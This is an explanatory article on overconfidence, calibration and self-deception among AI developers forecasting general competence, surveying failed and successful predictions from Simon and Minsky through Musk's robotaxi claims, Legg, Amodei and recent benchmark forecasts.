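# Overconfidence and self-deception among AI developers about how close their systems are to general competence

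## What does it mean to be overconfident or self-deceived about an AI system?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly announced that a machine was close to doing what people do, and many of the dates they gave have passed. On 22 April 2019, for example, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis (self-driving taxis) on the road in 2020. He expected some regulators to withhold approval but said the robotaxis would arrive "next year for sure", according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in June 2025, with 10 to 12 supervised cars. The fleet had grown to a little over 1,300 vehicles by the time the company announced its ten-millionth autonomous mile, according to a crowd-sourced count cited in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

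The forecast was wrong by a wide margin. Musk may have been unlucky, mistaken, self-deceived or simply trying to sell, and telling these apart requires defining some terms.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Overconfidence means overrating one's abilities, one's rank among others, or the accuracy of one's beliefs. Moore and Healy pointed out in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that researchers had studied these three errors under one name, as if they had the same causes.

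Overestimation is thinking that one performs better than one does. A student overestimates her score if she believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three. An engineering team makes the same mistake if it believes its car completes 99 of every 100 trips without human help when it completes 90.

Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others. Before Tesla's 2025 robotaxi launch, Musk called its technology "a general solution that works anywhere", in contrast to the city-by-city approach of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. A year later, Tesla reported 380,000 robotaxi miles without a safety monitor in the car, while Waymo had passed 220 million autonomous miles, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). Given those figures, a claim that Tesla was ahead in deployment would have been overplacement. A claim that it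 was growing faster is harder to dismiss, since Waymo needed ten years to drive its first 10 million miles. Kothari judges Tesla's early growth to be substantially faster, but it is unclear whether Tesla's own 10 million miles include supervised driving.

Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains the right answer. Moore and Healy report that such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time; Soll, Palley and colleagues put the figure at "as little as 50%" in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*. The prediction "next year for sure" amounts to a range one year wide, with almost no probability for anything later.

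The distinction matters because overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks people overestimate their own performance but believe that they are worse than others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy explain this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose that everyone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, the quiz turns out to be hard, and everyone scores 2. A quiz taker has only a rough feeling for how she did, so her estimate is a weighted average of what she expected and what she sensed:

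estimate = w × 5 + (1 − w) × 2

If w is one third, she puts her own score at 3, which is too high. About other people she knows even less, so she leans more on the original expectation. With w at two thirds she puts their scores at 4, and concludes that she did worse than they did. (The weights are only illustrative.)

Under this theory, a developer who meets an unexpectedly hard problem could overestimate its system without wishful thinking or vanity, by reasoning sensibly from poor information. The theory does not predict overplacement on a hard task, so something else must explain why a developer who struggles with such a problem is still sure of leading the field. The explanation may be a real lead, a motive or marketing.

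Overconfidence is also probably not a fixed trait of certain people. In a conference poster, Li (2024) compared the same participants on baseball forecasts, abstract puzzles and guessing weights, and found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable from task to task. Overprecision may be stable, depending on how it is measured. A founder's record with rockets or software is therefore weak evidence about his judgment of self-driving cars.

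### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference, across a set of forecasts, between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

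If a developer makes ten forecasts at 90% each and five come true, each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total squared error and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The developer's score is the average, 0.41. Someone who knew nothing about the subject and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. If nine of the ten had come true, the developer would have scored 0.09. The measure squares errors to penalize confident misses heavily.

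The 50% forecaster in this example is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless because they are the same for every event. A forecaster who gave 90% to the five events that happened and 10% to the five that did not would score 0.01, because she could tell them apart.

This arithmetic can't be applied to a single missed date without a stated probability. Suppose two engineers aim to launch a driverless service by December. One gives it a 30% chance but thinks the attempt is worthwhile because the payoff is large. The other gives it a 95% chance. Both miss the date. The first engineer thought this was the most likely outcome, while the second, if well calibrated, should miss only one such target in twenty. Their Brier scores on this one question are 0.09 and 0.90, but an outsider who has only the press release can't calculate either score without knowing the probabilities.

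A run of missed forecasts is stronger evidence of overconfidence than a single miss. If a forecaster correctly gives each of five independent predictions a 30% chance of coming true, all five will fail about 17% of the time. If the correct chance is 95% each, all five will fail about three times in ten million. But successive target dates for one product are not independent, because the same unsolved problem can make the developer miss all of them, so the second probability exaggerates the case against the forecaster. Musk's later forecast, that robotaxis would reach half the US population by the end of 2025, also failed. His two misses on one technology deserve more weight than one miss, but less than two misses on unrelated products would.

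### Two accounts of self-deception

Philosophers disagree about nearly everything to do with self-deception, including its definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) acknowledges. The traditional account models it on lying to someone else, with the self-deceiver knowing the truth and intentionally getting himself to believe the opposite. This raises two puzzles, since he would have to believe a proposition and its negation at once, and fall for a trick while knowing he was playing it.

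Defenders of the traditional account answer by dividing the person, either over time or within the mind. In the first case, an official might destroy the records of her wrongdoing and plant false ones, forget over the following months that she did so, and later sincerely believe her forgeries. Donald Davidson proposed the second kind of division. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* describes his model, in which a person can hold two contradictory beliefs as long as they stay separate and never combine into a single belief in a contradiction. Critics reply that most self-deception is nothing like the official's long scheme, and that dividing the mind raises new puzzles.

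Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, explains self-deception without an intention to deceive oneself. On his account, wanting something to be true biases how a person gathers and weighs evidence. This bias leads to the false belief, and the person need not believe the truth at any stage. He lists four ways this happens, and all four could occur in a self-driving car project. An engineer who badly wants the car to be ready may dismiss a crash as a freak event (negative misinterpretation) or take a rise in human interventions as a sign that the car now attempts harder streets (positive misinterpretation). He may also dwell on the smooth rides and overlook the others (selective focusing), or test mostly where he expects the car to do well (selective evidence-gathering).

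Experimental evidence supports the claim that desire can work in this way. In a study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, which Mele discusses at length, 75 women and 86 men read the same article alleging that caffeine put women at risk of a serious breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little and than the men, whom the article did not threaten. When the alleged danger was mild, the gap between heavy and light consumers among the women disappeared. The simplest explanation is that the threat made some readers more critical or less attentive, which does not require that they set out to fool themselves.

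Mele offers four conditions that together suffice for self-deception: the belief is false, the person treats the relevant data in a motivationally biased way, this treatment causes the belief in the normal way rather than through a freak chain of events, and the data the person has favour the opposite conclusion. He does not regard the last condition as necessary, because somebody who gathers evidence selectively may end up with data that support the false belief. For example, a company's managers who never commission tests that might give unwelcome results can truthfully say that all their data looked good.

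The main objection concerns selectivity, since people want many things to be true yet misjudge only some of them. Critics such as José Luis Bermúdez argue that an intention would explain the difference. Mele answers that people try to avoid the errors that would harm them most. If so, self-deception about an AI system should be more likely when false optimism would do the believer little harm and false pessimism would do a lot, for example when doubt would end the funding and other people would suffer the consequences of failure.

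On Mele's account, people deceive themselves when their desire for something to be true leads them to handle evidence in a biased way and so to believe it. This account is practical for judging developers because an outsider does not have to prove that anyone secretly knew the truth. The tendency may have evolved to help people persuade others, but why it exists is a separate question.

### Four explanations of a false claim

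A forecast that fails can have at least four explanations, and each leaves somewhat different traces.

| Explanation | What the speaker believed | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck on a reasonable bet | The odds were as the evidence suggested | A private forecast with a realistic probability; similar bets that paid off about as often as expected |
| Honest error | The claim was true, because of a mistake without a motive behind it | Prompt revision when contrary data arrive |
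| Self-deception | The claim was true, because the speaker wanted it to be | Personal money at stake, while the speaker explains bad data away or avoids collecting them |
| Deliberate exaggeration | The claim was false, or much less likely than stated | Private forecasts or internal documents gloomier than the public ones |

More than one of these explanations can apply at once. An executive who privately thinks a launch date has a 30% chance of being met, but publicly calls it certain, has made a bet that may be reasonable and has also exaggerated. Honest error also has ordinary causes, such as the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take.

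Private forecasts and bets mainly help to distinguish exaggeration from sincere belief. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, imagines a businesswoman who sees signs that her firm is failing, insists that things are picking up, and takes out a loan on that basis. Someone only pretending to be optimistic would be unlikely to borrow, so the loan shows that she is sincere, but it does not show how she came to her belief. A financial stake is weaker evidence of belief when it rewards success without a matching loss for failure. Musk's pay package, which Tesla shareholders approved in November 2025, includes a target of one million robotaxis in operation, the number he had promised for 2020. Such a deal is worth accepting even if success is unlikely, so it reveals little about what he expects.

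Internal documents are often less decisive than they look. Investors once sued Tesla over its 2017 production targets, alleging that factory staff had told Musk the goal was unreasonable. They lost, and according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021), the court did not treat such disagreement as enough by itself. A manager may hear the doubters and sincerely think they are wrong. Other investors sued over statements about self-driving made between 2019 and 2023, and they lost their appeal in the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). That case depended partly on Tesla's letters to California's motor vehicle regulator. According to *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal*, Tesla had not called Musk's timeline impossible in those letters, but had said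 he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". Such extrapolation could be an honest error, or self-deception if he chose the trend because he liked where it led. The courts were applying securities law, and the failure of a fraud claim does not show that the speaker reasoned well.

The best test for telling honest error from self-deception is how developers respond to contrary data. In July 2026 Musk and his executives spoke more guardedly about the rollout and discussed the obstacles city by city, which looks like learning. But *Tesla*, in the Austrian magazine trend, reports a further date from Musk for autonomous driving, 2027. Setting a new date after missing an old one may be a sensible update or the same error again, depending on what changed in the reasoning between the two.

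We can't tell from motive alone whether developers are exaggerating deliberately or deceiving themselves. Investors have valued Tesla on the promise of robotaxis and humanoid robots, at more than 166 times expected earnings according to BNN Bloomberg. That gives its managers a reason to exaggerate and an equally good reason to want the promise to be true, and self-deception starts with wanting something to be true.

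### General competence as a target

Many AI forecasts concern general competence, the ability to handle most tasks people handle, including unfamiliar ones, without task-specific help. This is much broader than a single task such as carrying passengers by car. Each part of the definition is difficult to test. Testing "most tasks" requires a list of tasks and a decision about whether to count them equally or by how much time people spend on them. Tasks are no longer unfamiliar once developers have seen the test and practised on it. Help can also be hard to see, since it may come from an engineer who prepares the system for the task or from staff who step in when it gets stuck.

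Musk's robotaxi promise was ambiguous even though it gave a number and a year. The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019) quotes him predicting over a million "robotaxis on the road" and then over a million cars with full self-driving. Fortune (2019) took him to mean a million cars with the technology ready for when Tesla switched the feature on. Under that reading, Tesla could meet much of the target without carrying any passengers. The later results also depend on what counts as a robotaxi. About 15% of the 2.5 million miles that paying customers had travelled by July 2026 were without a safety monitor in the car, and the rest may or may not count as robotaxi miles.

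A target like "human-level" or "general" intelligence leaves a developer far more room to reinterpret results. The developer can say that an ordinary job the system fails at was never part of the claim, or announce that the goal has been reached when the system passes an exam. A forecast that no result could contradict cannot be given a Brier score, and the forecaster never has to learn from it. To make a forecast checkable, a developer has to specify the tasks, the success rate, the help allowed, the date and who will judge.

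Developers have few outside incentives to be that specific. In 2024, a US district court dismissed the investors' self-driving case against Tesla. The company's lawyers had argued that several of the disputed statements on timing and safety were "mere puffing", too vague for any reasonable investor to rely on. According to Electrek, the judge agreed.

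## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

People have made many forecasts about AI since the 1950s that were specific enough to score. The most famous were far too optimistic. This doesn't establish a general bias, because bold failures are easier to remember than cautious forecasts, and since 2021 many careful forecasters have underestimated progress.

### Early forecasts

On 14 November 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a speech that he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. The speech, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. Computers would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology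 would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of such programs.

The chess prediction is the easiest to check. In 1957, computers were predicted to beat the world champion within ten years, but it took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). By 1967, no computer had proved an important new theorem, and psychologists had not turned most of their theories into programs. The music prediction is harder to judge because a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and critics can disagree about whether such music has aesthetic value.

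Simon knew he was extrapolating from a small sample. He warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", and his examples included one that told two written characters apart and one that played a fair game of checkers. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who remembers laughing at the prediction because he knew too much about chess. He misdates the speech, so his recollection is imperfect evidence, but he may well have understood the difficulty of the task better than the programmers did.

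Simon also made a well-known forecast that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man can do. Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The forecast was wrong whether the deadline was 1980 or 1985. In the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI. But he was forecasting that machines would be able to do all the work, even where employing people still made economic sense, and in 1980 they were nowhere near it.

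The most extreme early forecast is attributed to the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who may never have made it. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest. Minsky denied having said it as soon as he saw it in print, and in a later interview he called the quotation "made up".

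There are good reasons to believe Minsky. Darrach described watching Shakey push a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach. The article also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". But the disputed quotation isn't the only evidence of Minsky's optimism. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline was between 1992 and 1997, and that forecast failed too.

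Some early forecasters stated their uncertainty. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant between 1972 and 1989, provided that anyone managed it within a century. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. Neither machine appeared within its range, so Good's forecasts were still too precise, although he was more careful than most of his contemporaries.

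Many researchers expected slower progress than Simon, Minsky and Good did. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. The first group was wrong, but it was a minority. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, said in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

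Many of the optimists also changed their minds. Muehlhauser concludes that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was, and he knows of only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Investment surged again in the early 1980s, but mostly in "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. In 1984 senior researchers held a panel to warn colleagues that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter". If the optimists had made an honest error, one would expect them to revise their forecasts after contrary evidence.

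### A database of predictions

Collecting every prediction, not only the famous ones, should give a fairer picture. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Two researchers had assembled the database from the literature for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI).

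The predictions came in different forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the middle of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer of a group of experts. If someone predicted only partial or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged. The conversion took some judgment, such as deciding whether "within thirty years" was a range or an end date. The database also includes Armstrong's own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he says in *AI timeline prediction data* he no longer stands by.

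Predicted dates for AI clustered 16 to 25 years ahead, a range that included 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that expert predictions looked just like the 15 that had already failed. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them.

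The comparison between experts and others turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the database never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala used a column that recorded how people reached their predictions, where "expert authority" meant roughly that they relied on expert intuition without giving further reasons. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison.

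Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. Among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with general competence, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The groups are small, but the people most committed to building AGI expected it soonest, along with the futurists.

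Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but defended the broader conclusion that experts are poor at predicting AI. He pointed out that their predictions still disagreed widely and that many had failed. The disagreement is the stronger argument, because predictions were often fifty years apart and two such dates can't both be right.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a subtler problem with comparing newer predictions to failed ones. Short predictions fail first, so a set of failed predictions should look more optimistic than the full set it came from. Suppose that in 1990 three people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 40 years. By 2012 the first two predictions would have failed. Those two averaged 15 years, while all three averaged 23. If newer predictions look like the failed ones, they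 must therefore differ from the older predictions as a whole, which undermines the argument that they share the same errors.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, also compared older and newer predictions. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future. The six made before 1980 all put it less than 30 years away, which was the median for all the predictions. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time. The earliest public predictions were therefore probably unusually optimistic, though six is a small sample and Michie's survey suggests the opposite.

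Forecasters can reasonably keep predicting that AI is about 20 years away, even though such a date may also be self-serving, since it is close enough to attract interest and too far off to embarrass anyone soon. Suppose that AI depends on a breakthrough with a 3.4% chance of happening in any given year. The median wait is then 20 years, and it is still 20 years if a decade passes without the breakthrough. Repeated forecasts of about 20 years are therefore weak evidence of bias unless forecasters had information that should have changed their dates.

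The largest objection is to the sample. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with 65 predictions instead of 95. The project removed duplicates, survey results and entries that weren't about general AI, and added a few missing predictions. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of these came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI by 2018.

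Public predictions are also a biased sample of opinion, because people whose predictions are exciting have more reason to announce them. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than public predictions did. Surveys still have another selection effect, since people who think AI is close may be more likely to work on it. AI Impacts (2015) estimated that such effects could make experts' dates too early by decades. If so, the average expert can be too optimistic even if working in the field has made nobody more optimistic.

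### What today's developers predicted

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has made one of the longest-running forecasts. Discover Magazine's *The 4 Fallacies of Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 2008 he predicted human-level AI by the mid-2020s. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There’s a 50% Chance We’ll Hit AGI* reports that by the end of 2011 he gave even odds of reaching it by 2028, though Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* dates this forecast to 2009. The mid-2020s and 2028 forecasts are compatible if he thought the mid-2020s most likely but also gave substantial probability to much later years.

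Shane Legg has kept to his 2028 forecast for "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Legg expects "full AGI", which could also achieve exceptional feats such as developing new scientific theories, three to six years later.

A forecast should usually change as time passes, though Legg is often admired for keeping his the same. Suppose, for illustration, that he originally gave a 30% chance to AGI arriving before 2026, 20% to 2026 through 2028, and 50% to later or never. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, only the other 70% would remain, and the chance of its arriving by 2028 would be 20/70, or 29%. To stay at 50%, he would need to have seen faster progress than he expected, and he could reasonably say that language models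 provided it. "Minimal AGI" may also be an easier target than the human-level AI of the original forecast.

The deadline hasn't arrived, and because Legg gives even odds, neither outcome will tell us much about his calibration.

Elon Musk has made bold predictions about AGI, as he has about cars. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* includes his 2020 prediction of "vastly smarter" AI within five years and another that AI would be smarter than any human in 2025. Neither came with a test, but it is hard to argue that any system from 2025 was smarter than every human in every domain. The list also includes goals that Mark Zuckerberg set for Facebook. Discover Magazine reports that in 2015 he wanted the company to surpass people at vision, hearing, language and general cognition within ten years. This was a goal rather than a forecast, and Zuckerberg may have thought the odds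 of reaching it were poor.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. According to Keenable, AI later wrote around 25–30% of code at major companies, but companies measure this differently and the figure is not well supported.

Anthropic's own figures are better evidence, though the company is an unusually favourable case for the forecast because it makes Claude, a leading AI coding system. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. That was eight months after Amodei's first window ended and two months after his deadline for essentially all code. His forecast was further off if he meant the whole industry.

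Amodei's forecast was overconfident about the date, but he was right that a large change was coming, and a sceptical forecast could easily have been further off. Before February 2025, Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits. A March 2025 prediction that it would reach 20% by May 2026 would have been about 60 percentage points too low, while Amodei's "essentially all" was at most 20 points too high.

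The share of code written by AI is also weak evidence of who is running the work. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision. The company used its own models to make that assessment.

### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI systems would do on four benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing systems. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best system then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was about 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics, they expected about 57% and the result was about 68%.

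In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), Steinhardt reported that two of four benchmark results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Well-calibrated ranges would miss two or more of four independent results about 5% of the time. These results were not fully independent, because advances in AI can raise several scores at once, so the evidence against the forecasters is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests. The forecasters had still expected faster progress than Steinhardt himself did. The only result below their forecast was on a robustness benchmark, which tested whether an image classifier still works when somebody deliberately alters the images to fool it.

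These forecasters weren't alone. The blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that most experts were surprised by how quickly language models improved in 2022 and 2023.

Experts' forecasts from several years earlier were also too late for some tasks and too early for others, according to a comparison of forecasts with outcomes in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. They expected AI to write simple sorting algorithms in Python by 2026, but it did so in 2021. They expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, but none had done so when Asterisk made the comparison. Their forecast for answering easily searchable factual questions better than an expert was only a year off.

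The underestimates have continued. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) puts the experts' median date for AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition of AGI is demanding, requiring a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts who underestimate progress on benchmarks may also be predicting AGI too late, but nobody can check that yet.

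ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score by a leading AI system was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 63% in September in the foundation's standard set-up. Progress this fast can quickly make a forecast out of date, but it is evidence of a forecasting error only if somebody had forecast less.

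### Mixed results

Not all careful forecasts underestimated AI progress. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Javier Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that 69 had clear answers by June 2023. An earlier analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, from July 2021, found weak and inconclusive evidence that the forecasts had overestimated the pace of progress. That analysis came before the surprises of 2022, and the direction of the error can depend on when one checks.

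Metaculus forecasts of general AI have also moved later at times. In July 2026, its forecasters' date for "weakly general AI", a system that passes a fixed set of tests, was August 2028. For much of 2023 and 2024, it had been 2026 or 2027. The date therefore moved a year or two later over two or three years, which resembles the old pattern of AI remaining a few years away. But the same forecasters had moved their dates much earlier in 2022, so the later shift may partly correct an overreaction.

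*AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, has AI systems taking over AI research in 2027. Unusually, the group later graded its own predictions for 2025. They found that most of the qualitative predictions were on track, but that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a year's worth of predicted progress would take about eighteen months. The quantitative predictions were therefore too optimistic, though much closer than Simon's chess prediction.

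Readers who remember only the title of AI 2027 are likely to mistake 2027 for its authors' central estimate. In a discussion of the scenario, a commenter recalled that at publication Kokotajlo's median date was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Lifland replied that Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they began writing. He thought, reasonably, that it was fair to build a scenario around the most likely year as long as the authors were open about it and the year wasn't at the far end of their range.

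The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked his readers to give ranges for future AI developments, and the ranges turned out to be too narrow. Good made the same error, overprecision, in 1959. Both optimists and pessimists can make it, because an overly narrow range can miss on either side.

### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

Keenable lists 44 statements by 30 people whose deadlines had passed by August 2026, and 42 of them were too optimistic. Because Keenable set out to collect misses, the list can't show that AI forecasters are nearly always too optimistic.

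To measure calibration, we need to know how many predictions came true and how confident each forecaster was. The same 44 misses could have come from 440 predictions made with 90% confidence, which would mean the forecasters were perfectly calibrated, or from 60 such predictions, which would mean they were badly overconfident.

A list of missed deadlines is also biased towards overly optimistic predictions. A prediction such as "not in my lifetime" may be just as wrong as "within five years", but it sets no deadline that can be checked five years later. Keenable's two pessimistic entries, Hubert Dreyfus's doubts about computer chess in the 1960s and Brooks's prediction that the era of deep learning would end by 2020, were specific enough to be proved wrong.

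Probabilistic forecasts are also hard to score. Keenable includes Legg's forecast because he had said that AI might come earlier and it didn't, even though the date by which he gave it a 50% chance of arriving is still in the future. Counting that as a failure penalizes him for describing his uncertainty. Keenable acknowledges this problem and says that it grades deadlines, not motives, but it still counts the forecast in its total.

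The list does show that some people keep making the same kind of mistake, since six of the entries are Musk's. It could also supply the missed dates for a complete record of one person's forecasts, if somebody added the forecasts that came true and the probabilities given.

### Are forecasts too slow on benchmarks and too fast on real work?

Forecasters may underestimate how quickly AI systems improve on benchmarks, and overestimate how quickly that improvement becomes general competence that people can use. This hypothesis would reconcile much of the evidence. It fits the underestimates in the MATH contest and the Forecasting Research Institute's results, as well as the overestimates in early predictions of human-level AI, Amodei's coding forecast and robotaxi timelines.

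Forecasters have sometimes overestimated progress even where it is easy to measure. *AI 2027* predicted faster gains on measurable quantities than its authors later found. The experts in Asterisk's comparison expected a machine to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020. They also expected AI to beat novices at half of a set of Atari games after only 20 minutes of training by 2021. Neither prediction had come true. Perhaps forecasters mainly underestimated progress on tasks that large language models turned out to be good at, such as writing, coding and mathematics, whether or not those tasks were benchmarks.

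Part of the pattern could also arise because forecasts have more room to miss in one direction than the other. A forecaster who expects a score of 13% can be too high by at most 13 points, but too low by as many as 87. A forecaster who expects AGI in ten years can be too pessimistic by at most ten years, but too optimistic by a century. Even if forecasters are equally likely to miss in either direction, their biggest errors will therefore tend to be underestimates on new benchmarks and overoptimistic forecasts on near dates. Counting how often forecasts err each way would be fairer than comparing the largest misses, but hardly anyone has kept the complete records of developers' forecasts that this requires.

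The more serious difficulty is that the forecasts about benchmarks and those about real work came from different people. Steinhardt's forecasters were paid to be accurate and had nothing to sell. The most confident dates for general AI and for its use at work came largely from people who were building it and who gained from attention and investment. The difference between the two sets of forecasts may therefore reflect who made them. Asterisk's comparison avoids this problem by looking at experts' forecasts across many tasks, of which some were too early and others too late. The evidence for a consistent bias towards early dates is strongest for developers' public claims about general competence, while overprecision is common among forecasters of every kind.

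## Why do people infer a humanlike mind from success at one task?

Claims that a machine is close to general competence usually start from a real success. A program wins at chess, passes an exam or holds a fluent conversation, and observers conclude that it can do many other things too. They would probably be right to conclude this about a person who had done the same thing.

### How the inference works

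Someone who learns that a stranger has passed the bar exam will assume that she can also write a clear letter, follow an argument and remember what a client said five minutes ago. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), says that people use cues from how a person performs one task to estimate how well they might perform others. This habit is mostly reliable because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, as researchers have repeatedly found since the psychologist Charles Spearman's work in 1904.

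Exams for people leave out whatever nearly everyone can do. The bar exam doesn't test whether candidates can tell that a client is joking, because examiners take such abilities for granted. A pass is therefore good evidence of many abilities the exam doesn't test, but only if the candidate has the usual human abilities to begin with.

The strength of a test result as evidence of a wider ability depends on how often candidates without that ability would pass. Suppose 100 candidates take an accounting exam, and half of them understand accounting. If 90% of the candidates who understand it pass, and 10% of the others do, then 45 pass with understanding and 5 without. A candidate who passes therefore has a 90% chance of understanding accounting. Now suppose the candidates are programs trained on thousands of old exams, and 80% of those without understanding pass. Then 45 pass with understanding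 and 40 without, so a program that passes has only a 53% chance of understanding accounting. The same result is much weaker evidence in the second case because training on old exams gave the programs another way to pass.

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) distinguishes performance, which is success at a task, from competence, which is the wider ability one would expect of a person who succeeded at it. He gave chess as an example. Dozens of programs that ran on laptops had higher chess rankings than any person had ever achieved, but they couldn't explain in general terms why a type of move was good, and they could teach a human player only by serving as an opponent. He also discussed a program that correctly labelled a photo as a baby with a stuffed toy. It had no knowledge of how the parts of a baby fit together, so it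 might have labelled a collage of body parts as a baby, and it couldn't have told a robot where to hold the bottle.

Another of his examples, in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017), is a photo of people playing frisbee. A person who can describe the photo can also say roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether it is edible, but a captioning program of that time could not.

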